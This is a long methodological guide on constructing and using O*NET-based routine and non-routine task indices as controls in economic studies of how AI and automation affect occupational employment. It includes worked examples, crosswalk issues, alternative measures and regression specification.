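| Freedom to set tasks (reversed) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
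| Routine cognitive index | 1.23 | 0.46 | −0.72 | −1.73 |
| Analysing data | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Thinking creatively | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Interpreting information | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Non-routine analytical index | 0.38 | −0.12 | −0.86 | 2.56 |

The weighted mean rating for repeating the same tasks is 3.80 and the standard deviation is 0.60, so the clerks' rating of 4.5 becomes (4.5 − 3.80) / 0.60 = 1.17. Their exactness rating becomes 1.32 in the same way. Their freedom rating is 0.78 standard deviations below the mean, which becomes +0.78 after the reversal. The three add up to 3.27. The sums have a standard deviation of 2.66 across the four occupations, so the clerks' score is 3.27 / 2.66 = 1.23.

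If the researcher forgets the reversal, software developers rise from −1.73 to 0.41 on the routine cognitive index, above machine operators, who fall to −0.26. Clerks still rank first, at 1.37, so checking that they top the list would not catch the mistake. The mistake does the most damage in occupations such as software development, which a study of AI relies on because they combine high exposure with little routine work.

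Leaving out the employment weights does less harm. If each occupation counts equally, the developers' analytical score falls from 2.56 to 1.62 and the clerks' score from 0.38 to −0.07, but the order of the four occupations stays the same. In real data the difference can be larger, because the official classification divides some fields much more finely than others and an unweighted mean gives every entry, rather than every worker, equal weight.

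### Which release of O*NET

O*NET appears in numbered releases, with the main update each August. Release 27.0, from August 2022, is a natural choice for a study of generative AI because it came out three months before ChatGPT. *Census 2010 Occupation Code-Occupational Information Network (O\*NET) 26.1 Data* (Carpenter, Carr and colleagues, 2022) matches a slightly earlier release to 2010 Census codes, which saves work for anyone using household surveys that carry those codes. O*NET (2024) keeps an archive of old releases and a spreadsheet of data updates for researchers who follow occupations over time.

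Each O*NET release combines ratings from different years, because O*NET renews them for one batch of occupations at a time and keeps the existing ratings for the rest. Release 28.0 updated 90 occupations, according to an August 2023 edition of O*NET's *What's New?*. Release 30.0 brought new activity and context ratings for 78, according to O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*, and release 31.0, in August 2026, did so for 177. If O*NET rated no occupation twice across these three updates, they covered 345 of the 912 occupations with survey data, or over a third.

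Comparing two releases is therefore a poor way to measure change over a fixed period, because an occupation whose score did not change may not have been surveyed again. The files give a date for each rating, so a researcher who has to use a recent release can find the occupations with post-2022 dates and use their ratings from an older release instead. The dates can also differ within an index. Release 31.0 updated the ability ratings of only 157 occupations, against 177 for activities and context, so the non-routine manual index now mixes new and old ratings for some occupations.

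Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, scored task descriptions by how much they involve producing a first version of something, such as a draft or an estimate, rather than judging whether it is correct. Scores rebuilt on the 2026 O*NET release had a correlation of 0.996 with the earlier ones. This suggests that the choice of release matters little for the average occupation when scores are based on O*NET's task lists, but Gan did not use the survey ratings behind the five indices. The direct test is to build the indices from two releases, correlate them and check the ten occupations that moved most, because a high overall correlation can hide large changes in the few occupations most exposed to AI.

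Changes to the database can also break an old program. Around release 26, O*NET reworded the names of scales to match its questionnaires. The structured work scale now appears on O*NET's website as "Determine Tasks, Priorities and Goals", so a program that searches for the old name will miss it and may build the routine cognitive index from only the other two scales. Matching scales by code instead of name avoids this.

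O*NET 30.3, released in May 2026, reorganized the whole database. O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) lists renamed files, new terminology and a crosswalk from the old structure to the new one. A researcher who moves to 30.3 or later should look up all 16 codes in that crosswalk before running anything.

O*NET plans a larger change to Work Context, expanding it from 57 elements to 81 and adding elements on topics such as remote work and electronic monitoring. The plan also revises definitions and measurement methods, and O*NET describes it as a foundation for AI-assisted data collection. Six of the 16 scales come from Work Context, including all three in the routine cognitive index. After the revision, an occupation's score could change because of new wording or methods, even if the work stayed the same.

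Studies of earlier shocks need earlier O*NET releases, in which fewer occupations had been comprehensively updated. Only 580 had been by release 10.0, which adopted a 2006 list of occupations. The number for release 17.0 is 900, according to O*NET's *Production Database*. Before an occupation's first full update, its ratings came mainly from analysts who worked from existing descriptions. The Claude Pepper Center's *Census 2000 Occupation Code-Occupational Information Network (O*NET) 10.0 Data*, produced at Florida State University, makes it easy to attach the 10.0 ratings to the 2000 Census, but users still have to decide how to treat the occupations that had not been fully updated. For shocks before O*NET existed, economists use the older *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, and Dorn's website has scores based on its 1977 edition.

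### Weights, new codes and missing ratings

The weights should also predate the shock and stay fixed for the whole study. If they change from year to year, an occupation's score changes when employment elsewhere in the economy changes. For generative AI, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' May 2022 estimates are suitable. They pool survey rounds from November 2019 to May 2022, all before ChatGPT, and use the 2018 SOC, which is also the basis of recent O*NET releases. The 2005–2007 weights that Acemoglu and Autor used would leave newer occupations without a weight.

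The move from the 2010 to the 2018 SOC causes the most serious matching errors in AI research, because every computer occupation received a new code. Programmers went from 15-1131 to 15-1251, and two kinds of software developer became one, with a separate new code for software testers. A researcher who joins scores under the old codes to employment under the new ones will match data entry keyers, whose code did not change, but lose every computer occupation. The regression then includes exposed clerical jobs but not exposed programming jobs, so AI exposure and routine work look almost the same.

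O*NET made the switch in release 25.1, in November 2020, adding 62 occupations and changing the code, title or description of 345. For 53 occupations, it combined their predecessors' ratings and marked the results "Analyst - Transition" until new surveys could replace them. These ratings are usable, but two occupations split from one parent may have identical scores, which understates how much their work differs.

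When two old codes merge into a new one, the new score should be the average of the two, weighted by employment before the merger. When one code splits, each part inherits the old score. A code that splits between several others needs a crosswalk with shares, and dividing it equally is a guess, so the researcher ought to try other splits. The 2010 classification put personal care aides among personal service workers, and the 2018 version moved them to healthcare support. Without a crosswalk, a plot of employment by broad group will show employment suddenly rising in healthcare support and falling in personal services, even though no one changed jobs.

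The American Community Survey switched to Census codes based on the new classification with its 2018 data, and the monthly Current Population Survey switched in January 2020. Dorn's files stop at the 2010 Census codes, so a study that runs from 1980 to 2025 first has to translate the newest codes into the 2010 ones.

Some occupations have no ratings. O*NET's current list has 1,016 titles, of which 923 have data. Most of the others are military occupations or residual categories such as "office and administrative support workers, all other". A reasonable fix is to give each residual category the weighted average score of its closest neighbours in the classification, then repeat the analysis without the residual categories. Letting the software treat blank ratings as zero is worse, because the scale runs from 1 to 5 and the occupation gets an impossibly low score. In the worked example, a 0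 for repeating the same tasks would be more than six standard deviations below the mean. Zeros that enter after standardization are harder to notice, because 0 is then the score of an average occupation, but they can be detected as a cluster of occupations at exactly 0.

O*NET also flags ratings that are too imprecise to publish with confidence. An index needs all its scales, so dropping every flagged rating can remove whole occupations. It is better to keep these ratings and test whether the results depend on them.

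### The 2021 break in employment estimates

Studies of occupational employment often take their outcome from the same Bureau of Labor Statistics survey that supplies the weights. The Bureau changed its estimation method with the May 2021 estimates. It previously weighted the responses of sampled employers, and it now uses a statistical model to predict the staffing of employers that did not respond or were not in the sample. This change alone can make the May 2020 and May 2021 figures differ, and it came just before the period in which researchers look for effects of generative AI.

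The break looks like a jump between 2020 and 2021 in many occupations at once, often largest in small ones. The pandemic happened at about the same time, so readers cannot separate its effects from those of the new method by looking at a chart. The new method could explain part of the decline in data entry keyers between 2011 and 2021, but not the decline before 2011.

The survey also makes changes in employment hard to date, because each annual estimate pools six rounds of responses over three years. The May 2023 figures, for instance, include employers who answered in November 2020. A sudden drop in employment therefore shows up gradually, and a researcher looking for a break in a particular year may miss it. The Bureau discourages using the estimates as a time series. For changes over a year or two, payroll records or the Current Population Survey are safer, though the latter has few respondents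 in each occupation. With the Bureau's estimates, starting the comparison in 2021 at least keeps the method constant.

### Checking the finished indices

Printing the ten highest and ten lowest occupations on each index is a useful first check. Bookkeepers, tellers and data entry keyers should rank near the top for routine cognitive work, sewing machine operators for routine manual work, and truck drivers and roofers for non-routine manual work. If actors or chief executives appear among the most routine cognitive jobs, the reversal was probably done incorrectly.

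Average scores for broad groups are a harder test. The next table gives the averages Acemoglu and Autor report from applying their O*NET scores to the American workforce in the 1980 Census.

| Index | Professional, managerial, technical | Clerical, sales | Production, operators | Service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analytical | 1.21 | −0.29 | −0.36 | −0.91 |
| Non-routine interpersonal | 1.05 | −0.37 | −0.36 | −0.40 |
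| Routine cognitive | −0.34 | 0.49 | 0.13 | −0.61 |
| Routine manual | −0.88 | −0.47 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Non-routine manual | −0.81 | −0.58 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Offshorability | 0.23 | 0.64 | −0.55 | −0.34 |

A newer release with newer weights will not reproduce these numbers exactly, but the large values should mostly keep their signs and the groups their order. Professionals should score below average on routine cognitive work, even though many of them do very exact work. A positive score suggests that the freedom scale has the wrong sign. Production workers should score almost equally high on the two manual indices. This similarity comes from the scales themselves, and a regression that includes both indices will estimate each one's effect imprecisely.

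After each merge, the researcher should calculate the share of employment that still has a score, separately for each broad occupational group, because overall coverage can be 95 percent even when every computing occupation has lost its score. At the end of step 4, each index should have a weighted mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If it does not, usually the weights in step 4 differ from those in step 2 or the data contain duplicate rows.

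### Workers, firms and regions

When the data follow individual workers, each person gets the scores of the occupation they held before the shock. Someone who was a bookkeeper in October 2022 and is now a care assistant should keep the bookkeeper's scores, because AI may have caused the move. If job titles are unreliable, it helps to use each person's most common occupation over the two or three years before the shock.

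People who had no job before the shock have no pre-shock occupation from which to take scores. They include many of the workers aged 22 to 25 in the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. For them, the researcher can count employment by occupation and age group and attach the occupation's pre-shock scores to each group.

For a firm, the score is an average over its workforce. If s(f,o) is the share of firm f's employees who worked in occupation o before the shock, and T(o) is the occupation's score on one index, then

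T(f) = Σ s(f,o) × T(o).

A company with 60 clerks and 40 software developers from the worked example has a routine cognitive score of 0.6 × 1.23 − 0.4 × 1.73, or about 0.05. If AI then allowed it to cut 30 of the clerks, the score would fall to −0.46, and the company would look much less routine although neither kind of job had changed. A control based on current shares would absorb part of AI's effect, while shares from before the cut keep the score at 0.05. In a small firm a single resignation can shift the shares noticeably, so an average over several earlier years is steadier than one payroll month.

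The same formula works for industries, using the Bureau of Labor Statistics' staffing figures by industry instead of the firm's payroll. It assumes that an occupation involves the same work everywhere, so a secretary in a hospital and one in a law firm receive the same score. This makes industries look more alike than they are.

Regional studies need an extra step. Economists often use commuting zones, groups of counties with many commuters between them and few to places outside, because each is close to a single labour market. Public census files do not identify these zones. They give a larger or differently shaped area for each respondent, which may straddle two zones. Dorn's crosswalks give the fraction of each area that belongs to each zone. If an area has 10,000 clerks, and 70 percent of it falls in one zone and 30 percent in another, the researcher counts 7,000 clerks in the first and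 3,000 in the second. The researcher adds these counts over all areas to get employment by occupation in each zone, then calculates pre-shock shares and applies the formula.

The split assumes that workers in every occupation are spread across the area in the same proportions as the rest of the population, so a zone that contains a city's office district can end up with too few clerks. The crosswalks also go out of date when the survey areas change. Dorn's file for the American Community Survey from 2012 onwards uses areas drawn after the 2010 Census, and the survey adopted new boundaries in 2022. The file therefore works for pre-shock shares from 2019 or 2021, but employment in 2024 requires a new crosswalk or data by county.

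Some studies use the share of a zone's workers in highly routine occupations instead of the average score. Either way, zones differ much less than occupations do, since every zone has clerks, cleaners and managers. An increase of one standard deviation across occupations is therefore far larger than the differences between zones. Standardizing the scores again across zones gives a coefficient that reflects a difference found in the data.

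The base year has to be earlier for slower shocks. Robots and imports from China spread over decades, and a firm or region may have adjusted its workforce before the study period begins. Dorn's geographic files go back to 1950, so a researcher can measure a zone's occupations well before the machines or imports arrived. But occupation shares from several decades earlier describe the zone's later workforce less accurately.

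## Choosing among measures of routine work

Economists have scored routine work in many other ways. Jeong and Lee (2024), in *Measuring Routine and Cognitive Task Indices Using Large Language Models*, count about six earlier methods and note that findings on job polarization depend heavily on which one a researcher uses. A score used as a control should capture the work that was already declining before the new technology arrived, and it should be one that the technology could not have changed. Few measures meet both conditions for every period.

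### Scores from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) measured each of the five kinds of work with one rating from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*. Mihaylov and Tijdens (2019) describe the ratings in *Measuring the Routine and Non-Routine Task Content of 427 … Occupations*.

| Kind of work | Dictionary rating | Variable |
|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analytical | Mathematics needed for the job | GED-MATH |
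| Non-routine interactive | Responsibility for directing, controlling and planning | DCP |
| Routine cognitive | Working to set limits, tolerances or standards | STS |
| Routine manual | Finger dexterity | FINGDEX |
| Non-routine manual | Coordinating eye, hand and foot | EYEHAND |

Later studies merged the five measures into three. The abstract score is the average of GED-MATH and DCP, the routine score is the average of STS and FINGDEX, and the manual score is EYEHAND alone. The task scores on Dorn's website take this form.

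The 1977 edition of the Dictionary of Occupational Titles describes jobs as they were before most offices had computers, so it is the natural source for a study of computers that starts in 1980. The last edition came out in 1991, which makes it a poor source for a study of generative AI.

Jeong and Lee quote critics who object that the older routine ratings leave out repetition and that finger dexterity is an odd sign of routine work. The five newer indices include repetition but count manual dexterity as non-routine. A job that depends on nimble hands can therefore look routine on the older ratings and non-routine on the newer indices.

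Autor and Dorn reduced the three scores to one in their 2013 study of low-skill service jobs. With R, M and A for an occupation's routine, manual and abstract scores in 1980, its routine task intensity is

RTI = ln R − ln M − ln A.

An occupation that scores 6 on routine, 2 on abstract and 0.5 on manual work has an RTI of 1.79. If its manual score were 0.25, its RTI would be 2.48, the same as if its routine score had doubled. Because small differences in manual or abstract scores near zero change the RTI so much, Autor and Dorn raised the lowest of these scores to the 5th percentile. Logarithms require positive numbers, so the formula doesn't work on the five Acemoglu–Autor indices, which are negative for many occupations. Researchers who want an RTI from O*NET usually subtract the standardized non-routine scores from the routine ones.

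For regions, Autor and Dorn used the routine employment share. They ranked occupations by RTI and drew a line so that those above it held a third of US employment in 1980. If s(z,o) is the share of workers in commuting zone z who have occupation o, the measure is

RSH(z) = Σ s(z,o), summed over the occupations above the line.

A share of 0.35 means that 35 percent of the zone's workers are in highly routine occupations, so the measure is easy to interpret. But it gives no weight to occupations just below the cutoff.

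### Deming's two ratings and plain occupation groups

Deming (2015), in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market*, measures routine work by averaging two ratings from the 1998 O*NET, one for how automated the job is and one for how important it is to repeat the same physical or mental activities over and over. Deming pairs this with a social skill score, the average of O*NET's ratings for coordination, negotiation, persuasion and social perceptiveness.

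Deming's results with the social skill score are a good reason not to merge analytical and interpersonal work into one abstract score. He found that since 1980 employment had grown strongly in occupations that demand both cognitive and social skill, and had fallen in those that demand a lot of mathematics but little social skill. Averaging the two kinds of work would hide that difference.

The automation rating is a bigger problem because people who work alongside advanced machines may report a highly automated job even if their own tasks follow no fixed rules. Deming's score places engineers, software developers, computer scientists and airline pilots in the more routine half of occupations. A study of generative AI that used this score would lose its best examples of exposed jobs with little routine work.

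Researchers can use broad occupation groups instead of scales. Acemoglu and Autor built the five indices but used occupation groups for most of their chapter, because O*NET had some 400 scales and it was rarely obvious which of them best represented a kind of task. In their grouping, managers, professionals and technicians stand for non-routine cognitive work, clerical and sales workers for routine cognitive work, production workers and operators for routine manual work, and service workers for non-routine manual work.

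In a regression, each group gets its own indicator variable, equal to 1 for occupations in the group and 0 for the rest. The regression compares data entry keyers with other clerical workers instead of with managers or cleaners. Anything that affected all clerical jobs equally drops out, even if no scale exists for it. Autor sees the method's transparency as an advantage, because occupation codes come with the data and leave little to adjust.

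Autor objects that official classifications group jobs by the service they provide. Office clerks and machine operators are in different groups, although both do a lot of routine work. Truck drivers and food service workers are also in different groups, although both do non-routine manual work. The broad groups also mix tasks: the production group contains electricians as well as assemblers. In studies of AI, indicator variables for these groups remove most of the useful variation where a whole group is exposed, as in computing. They work best as a check on the five indices. If the estimated effect of AI changes a lot when the groups replace the indices, the researcher has to find out which occupations are responsible.

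### What a single score hides

Suppose that employment growth depends on routine cognitive work (RC), non-routine analytical work (NRA) and AI exposure:

growth = a + b₁ RC + b₂ NRA + c × exposure + error.

Replacing the two indices with RTI = RC − NRA gives

growth = a + b (RC − NRA) + c × exposure + error.

This is the same regression with b₂ forced to equal −b₁. If one more standard deviation of routine work lowers growth by 2 percentage points, one more standard deviation of analytical work has to raise it by exactly 2 percentage points. The task model doesn't require this, and computers may have destroyed clerical jobs much faster than they created analytical ones.

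The table again uses the invented economy of clerks, machine operators, cleaners and software developers. In this economy, growth falls by 2 points a year for each standard deviation of routine cognitive work, rises by 0.5 points for each standard deviation of analytical work, and is unaffected by AI.

| | Clerks | Machine operators | Cleaners | Software developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine cognitive index | 1.23 | 0.46 | −0.72 | −1.73 |
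| Non-routine analytical index | 0.38 | −0.12 | −0.86 | 2.56 |
| RTI | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.14 | −4.29 |
| True growth, relative to average | −2.3 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 4.7 |
| Growth that RTI predicts | −1.1 | −0.7 | −0.2 | 5.4 |
| Growth left unexplained | −1.2 | −0.3 | 1.2 | −0.6 |

RTI explains less than half of the clerks' decline. It also leaves developers below their predicted growth and cleaners above it, so the occupations that AI can affect look worse than they should. With exposure scores of 0.6 for clerks, 0.1 for operators, 0 for cleaners and 0.7 for developers, the regression with RTI estimates that full exposure cuts growth by 3.4 points a year. It therefore attributes a loss of about 2 points a year among clerks to a technology that had no effect. With both indices in the regression, the estimated effect is zero.

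Another problem is that the cleaners do so little analytical work that their RTI is above average, even though their work is less routine than average. Caunedo, Keller and Shin (2022), in *Technology and the Task Content of Jobs across the Development Spectrum*, found the same thing across countries. The high RTI of developing countries is due at least as much to how little non-routine work their jobs contain as to how much routine work they contain.

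Testing the restriction takes one extra variable in the two-index case, because

b₁ RC + b₂ NRA = b₁ (RC − NRA) + (b₁ + b₂) NRA.

If the regression includes both RTI and NRA, the coefficient on NRA is b₁ + b₂, which is zero when the restriction holds. In the example it is −1.5. The usual t-test on that coefficient tests the restriction.

An RTI that adds the two routine indices and subtracts the three non-routine ones imposes four restrictions. The researcher runs the regression once with RTI alone and once with all five indices, then compares the sums of squared residuals, S_R and S_U:

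F = [(S_R − S_U) / 4] / [S_U / (n − k)].

Here n is the number of occupations and k the number of coefficients in the longer regression. With 400 occupations, 7 coefficients, S_R = 520 and S_U = 500, F is 3.9. The 5 percent critical value is about 2.4, so the test rejects the single score. For Autor and Dorn's version, the longer regression contains ln R, ln M and ln A, and the test has two restrictions. If the errors are clustered or differ in variance, a Wald test from the statistical software should replace the formula.

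A failure to reject is weaker evidence, because imprecise estimates, such as those for the two overlapping manual indices, rarely lead to rejection. Comparing the two estimates of the AI effect is more useful. If they differ enough to change the conclusion, the five indices are the safer choice whatever the F-test result. With hundreds of occupations, four more coefficients use up only a small share of the degrees of freedom. A single score makes more sense with a few dozen regions, or when the aim is to describe a trend in one number.

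### Surveys, job adverts and language models

Every measure described so far gives all workers in an occupation the same score, and most hold that score fixed over time. Autor points out that tasks within occupations probably shift in the same direction as employment between occupations, so fixed scores understate the total change. German surveys in which workers list their main activities support this, showing that most of the change in German work between 1979 and 1999 happened within detailed occupations. However, the list of activities varied from one survey to the next, which makes the trend less reliable.

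Asking workers whether their job is routine does not work well. In a 2008 US survey, Autor and the sociologist Michael Handel asked people how much of their day they spent on short, repetitive tasks. Managers and professionals reported little, as expected, but food service workers, cleaners and security guards reported about as much as clerks, and transport workers reported considerably more. A delivery driver finds the work repetitive even if it is hard to automate. Autor now suggests asking workers which common tasks they do and having experts decide which of those are routine for a machine.

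European surveys distinguish two meanings of "routine": repetitiveness and standardization. Eurofound's *Fewer routine jobs but more routine work* measures repetitiveness (repetitive hand movements, short repetitive tasks and monotony) separately from standardization. Eurofound (2025) describes a newer source, an EU Labour Force Survey module on job skills, with questions on standardization, repetitiveness, autonomy and the use of digital devices. Standardization is closer to what economists mean by routine, since it concerns whether rules for the work already exist.

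*The routine content of occupations* sorts occupations in 20 OECD countries into four levels of routine intensity, using the median answers of workers in each occupation. In 2012, 46 percent of employed people worked in the two least routine levels. More routine occupations tended to have less-skilled workers, but the link was not very strong, so a control for education cannot replace a control for routine work.

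Scores based on job adverts can vary by year and by firm. Researchers usually list words that signal each kind of work and count how often they appear per thousand words. Enghin Atalay and colleagues applied this method to American newspaper adverts from 1950 to 2000 and found that much of the move away from routine tasks happened within narrow job titles. But adverts describe vacancies, not existing jobs, and employers may not mention tasks that applicants take for granted. A firm that adopts AI may also rewrite its adverts, so only text from before the technology arrived is safe to use as a control.

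Language models can score the thousands of task statements in O*NET much faster than people can. Jeong and Lee had GPT-4 and Claude Opus 3 each give 23,825 statements a routine score from 0 to 1. They averaged the two scores for each task, then averaged the task scores within each occupation. The models gave similar scores, 0.3 and 0.4, to resolving customer complaints. For preparing page layouts for a printer, GPT-4 gave 0.7 and Claude gave 0.4, because GPT-4 put more weight on the mechanical steps and Claude on the design decisions.

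Jeong and Lee acknowledge that repeated runs give slightly different scores. Their definition of routine work is a larger problem for studies of AI. Their instructions reserve a score of 1 for tasks that current technology can do without human oversight, so the score partly measures exposure to the technology of 2024. Used as a control, it would absorb some of AI's effect. They also acknowledge that this definition makes the scores unsuitable for work before 2000. Finally, they place construction among the highly routine occupations, whereas the five indices treat roofers and electricians as non-routine.

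Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, used GPT-4 to classify tasks as routine or non-routine. Aggregated by occupation, these labels correlate highly with an RTI built from the Acemoglu–Autor indices, which suggests that language models add little when a study only needs to control for how routine an occupation is. They are more useful when a study needs a label for each task. Kogan and colleagues, for example, compared the text of routine tasks with that of major patents to build a measure of labour-saving technology that varies from year to year.

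### Whether automation removes the expert tasks

Two occupations with the same routine score can have opposite changes in employment and wages. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compare accounting clerks with stock and inventory clerks. Both groups did many tasks that computers took over. Between 1980 and 2018, employment of bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their real hourly wage rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Over the same period, employment of stock and inventory clerks rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, while their wage fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

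Autor and Thompson explain this by the tasks that remained. Computers automated the simpler bookkeeping and left accounting clerks with problems that need specialized knowledge. Fewer people could do the job, and those who could earned more. For inventory clerks, computers automated the harder tasks, such as checking stock against records and computing prices, and left counting and shelving. More people could do that work, so employment grew and pay fell. They assume that the tasks in a job stay bundled, so whoever holds the job must do every task that is not automated.

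Autor and Thompson measure expertise from the words in each task description. A word signals expertise if it is rare in everyday English and tends to appear in a predictable field such as engineering or plumbing. An occupation's expertise is the average over its tasks. Autor and Thompson also compare task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks each occupation lost, kept or gained, using a language technique that places similar sentences close together.

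The version most useful as a control needs only the 1977 tasks. It is the change in average expertise that would follow if an occupation lost all its routine tasks:

expected change = average expertise of non-routine tasks − average expertise of all tasks.

Suppose an accounting clerk has two routine tasks with expertise levels of 2 and 3, and two other tasks with levels of 6 and 7. Removing the routine tasks raises the job's average expertise from 4.5 to 6.5. Suppose an inventory clerk has routine tasks at 5 and 6 and other tasks at 1 and 2. Removing the routine tasks lowers that job's average from 3.5 to 1.5. Half of each clerk's tasks are routine, so both jobs would have the same routine score.

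Across 303 occupations, Autor and Thompson found that rising expertise was associated with higher wages and lower employment, while occupations that gained tasks grew. A single coefficient on routine content would average these opposing effects, which may be why wages in routine occupations did not fall consistently even as jobs disappeared. They concede another explanation for the lower employment, which is that accounting clerks may have become so productive that firms needed fewer of them. Their model rules this out by assuming that demand for an occupation's work is fairly responsive to its price.

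In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) apply the argument to AI. If AI does the most complex part of a job, more people can enter it and wages tend to fall. A researcher can calculate the expected change from losing AI-exposed tasks in the same way, but that number is a measure of exposure to AI, and only the change expected from older, rule-based automation is a control.

### Measures for other countries

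O*NET describes American jobs, so applying its ratings to another country assumes that people there do the same work under the same job title. But a professional in a poorer country may have fewer computers, less-educated colleagues and a different place in the supply chain. Researchers also need a crosswalk from the American occupation codes to the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO), which most other countries use.

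Mihaylov and Tijdens avoided having to choose among scales by using all 3,264 tasks in the descriptions of 427 ISCO occupations. They judged one by one whether computer-controlled technology could do them. An occupation's score for each kind of work is the share of its tasks of that kind, so a rare task has the same weight as a daily one. Their scores correlate moderately to strongly with those of Acemoglu and Autor. In 16 percent of the occupations, which employ about 11 percent of Dutch workers, at least 70 percent of the tasks were routine. The ISCO descriptions are the same for every country, though, so using this measure still requires assuming that a clerk in Ghana does the same work as a clerk in the Netherlands.

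In *Technology, Skills, and Globalisation*, Lewandowski, Park and colleagues (2019) used surveys of workers in 47 countries to capture differences in the work itself. They chose the combination of questions whose average answers in American occupations best matched the Acemoglu–Autor indices, then applied it to the other countries. Their routine cognitive measure is higher for workers who fill out forms, cannot change the order of their tasks, and give no speeches or presentations. They define RTI as this score minus the average of the analytical and interpersonal scores.

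The survey scores have a correlation with the American indices of 0.77 for analytical work but 0.55 for routine cognitive work, so the routine cognitive score accounts for only about 30 percent of the variation in the original. Giving presentations raises the interpersonal score and lowers the routine one, so RTI counts that answer twice. The surveys also share only one question on physical work, which rules out separate routine and non-routine manual scores. Even so, the choice of questions alone can't easily explain the main finding that managers, professionals and technicians do clearly more routine work in poorer countries. The pattern for middle- and low-skilled occupations is less regular.

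Caunedo and colleagues criticize this method because it rescales answers from surveys with different response options, and because many people in the poorest countries skipped the questions about reading (63 percent in Ghana). They also object to matching workers' answers to O*NET, which they describe as the work of experts. That objection is weaker because workers supply most of the O*NET ratings in the five indices.

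Their own method relies on questions about computer use, which both surveys asked in identical form and almost everyone answered. In the 33 mostly richer countries with full questionnaires, they estimated for each broad occupation o and country c

task score(o,c) = α(o) + β(o) × computer use(o,c) + error.

They then used the estimates to predict task scores in nine poorer countries and built measures of all five kinds of work from those scores. The predictions barely changed when they let the relationship vary with national income. But because the scores for at least those nine countries come from computer use, they cannot serve as an independent control in a study of computers.

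Like Lewandowski and colleagues, Caunedo and colleagues found that the same occupation contains more routine work in developing countries, and that this accounts for more of the difference between countries than the mix of occupations does. The two teams disagree about the trend. Caunedo and colleagues found that since 2006 employment has moved away from routine occupations at a similar pace in nearly all countries. *Global Divergence in the De-routinization of Jobs* (2022), a follow-up to the Lewandowski study, combined country-specific scores with employment in 87 countries from 2000 to 2017 and found that countries were moving apart in how routine their work is. The samples, periods and scores all differ, so a researcher studying technology in poorer countries should try both sets of scores.

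### Which measure suits which study

| Study | Measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI and US occupations | Five indices from a release before ChatGPT | They separate exposed clerical work from exposed programming |
| Computers and US occupations since 1980 | Abstract, routine and manual scores from the 1977 Dictionary, entered separately | The ratings predate most office computers |
| Computers or imports across commuting zones | Routine employment share from a base year before the shock | One readable number suits data with few regions |
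| Jobs that depend on working with other people | Deming's social skill score with the routine cognitive index | It keeps social and analytical work apart without the automation rating |
| Any US study, as a check | Broad occupation groups | They require no choice of scales |
| Changes in tasks within occupations | Repeated worker surveys or job adverts | Fixed occupation scores cannot show them |
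| Particular inventions matched to particular tasks | Task labels from a language model | The match needs a label for each task |
| Wages in routine occupations | Five indices plus the expected change in expertise | Equally routine jobs can gain or lose expertise |
| One European country | Mihaylov and Tijdens's scores or Eurofound's survey questions | Both avoid American job ratings |
| Rich and poor countries together | Scores from Lewandowski and colleagues and from Caunedo and colleagues | The same job title covers different work |

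## Putting the indices into a regression

Once every occupation has its scores, the researcher adds them to the regression that estimates the technology's effect. The simplest version has one row per occupation and compares employment before the technology arrived with employment afterwards:

Δln E(o) = a + β X(o) + γ₁ RC(o) + γ₂ RM(o) + γ₃ NRA(o) + γ₄ NRI(o) + γ₅ NRM(o) + e(o).

Δln E(o) is the change in the logarithm of employment in occupation o, which is close to the percentage change when the change is small. X(o) is the occupation's exposure to the technology. The next five variables are the routine cognitive, routine manual, non-routine analytical, non-routine interpersonal and non-routine manual indices, and e(o) is the error term. If X is standardized and β is −0.02, employment in an occupation one standard deviation more exposed than another with the same five scores grew about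 2 percentage points less, on average.

Each γ reflects whatever else happened to that kind of work during the period. In Gan's white-collar regression for 2019 to 2025, employment grew about 5 percent less for each extra standard deviation of routine task intensity, holding the AI measures constant. Office software may be part of the reason, but so may offshoring, the pandemic and any effect of AI that the exposure measures missed. The coefficient is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of computers, but this is acceptable because the index is included to keep those influences out of β.

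The equation leaves out any occupation without an employment figure at both dates. In Gan's data, 51 white-collar occupations had figures for 2022 to 2024 but none for 2019, largely because the official classification had given data scientists and others new codes. Including them changed the slope on the share of tasks that AI can do from −0.14 to −0.11.

### What happens when an index is left out

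Suppose that growth y depends on exposure X and one index T, both standardized, so that

y = βX + γT + e,

where e is unrelated to either. A researcher who leaves out T and regresses y on X alone gets the slope b = Cov(X, y) / Var(X). Substituting the equation for y gives

b = β + γ × Cov(X, T) / Var(X).

For standardized variables the last ratio is the correlation between exposure and the index, ρ, so

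b = β + γρ.

By the omitted-variable formula, leaving an index out of the regression biases the estimate by the index's own effect multiplied by its correlation with exposure. This bias is zero only if the effect or the correlation is zero.

Suppose a technology's true effect is −0.02. Analytical work was growing for other reasons, with an effect of +0.03, and has a correlation of 0.6 with exposure. Without the analytical index, the estimate is −0.02 + 0.03 × 0.6 = −0.002, and the researcher concludes that the technology did almost nothing. If the omitted index is instead routine cognitive content, with an effect of −0.03 and a correlation of 0.5, the estimate is −0.02 − 0.03 × 0.5 = −0.035, nearly double the true loss.

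AI exposure tends to rise with both kinds of work, so both errors can occur together. If the two indices are uncorrelated, the same numbers give four possible estimates.

| Indices in the regression | Estimated effect of exposure |
|---|---|
| Neither | −0.017 |
| Routine cognitive only | +0.004 |
| Non-routine analytical only | −0.043 |
| Both | −0.020 |

The regression with no controls comes close to the truth because its two errors happen to nearly cancel. Adding routine cognitive content removes one error and enlarges the other. Among occupations with equal routine scores, analytical content rises by 0.6 / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.8 for each unit of exposure, so the estimate is −0.02 + 0.03 × 0.8 = +0.004. A study that controls for routine work alone can therefore produce a worse estimate than one with no controls. This is the main reason to enter all five indices together, even when the decline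 of routine work is the only concern.

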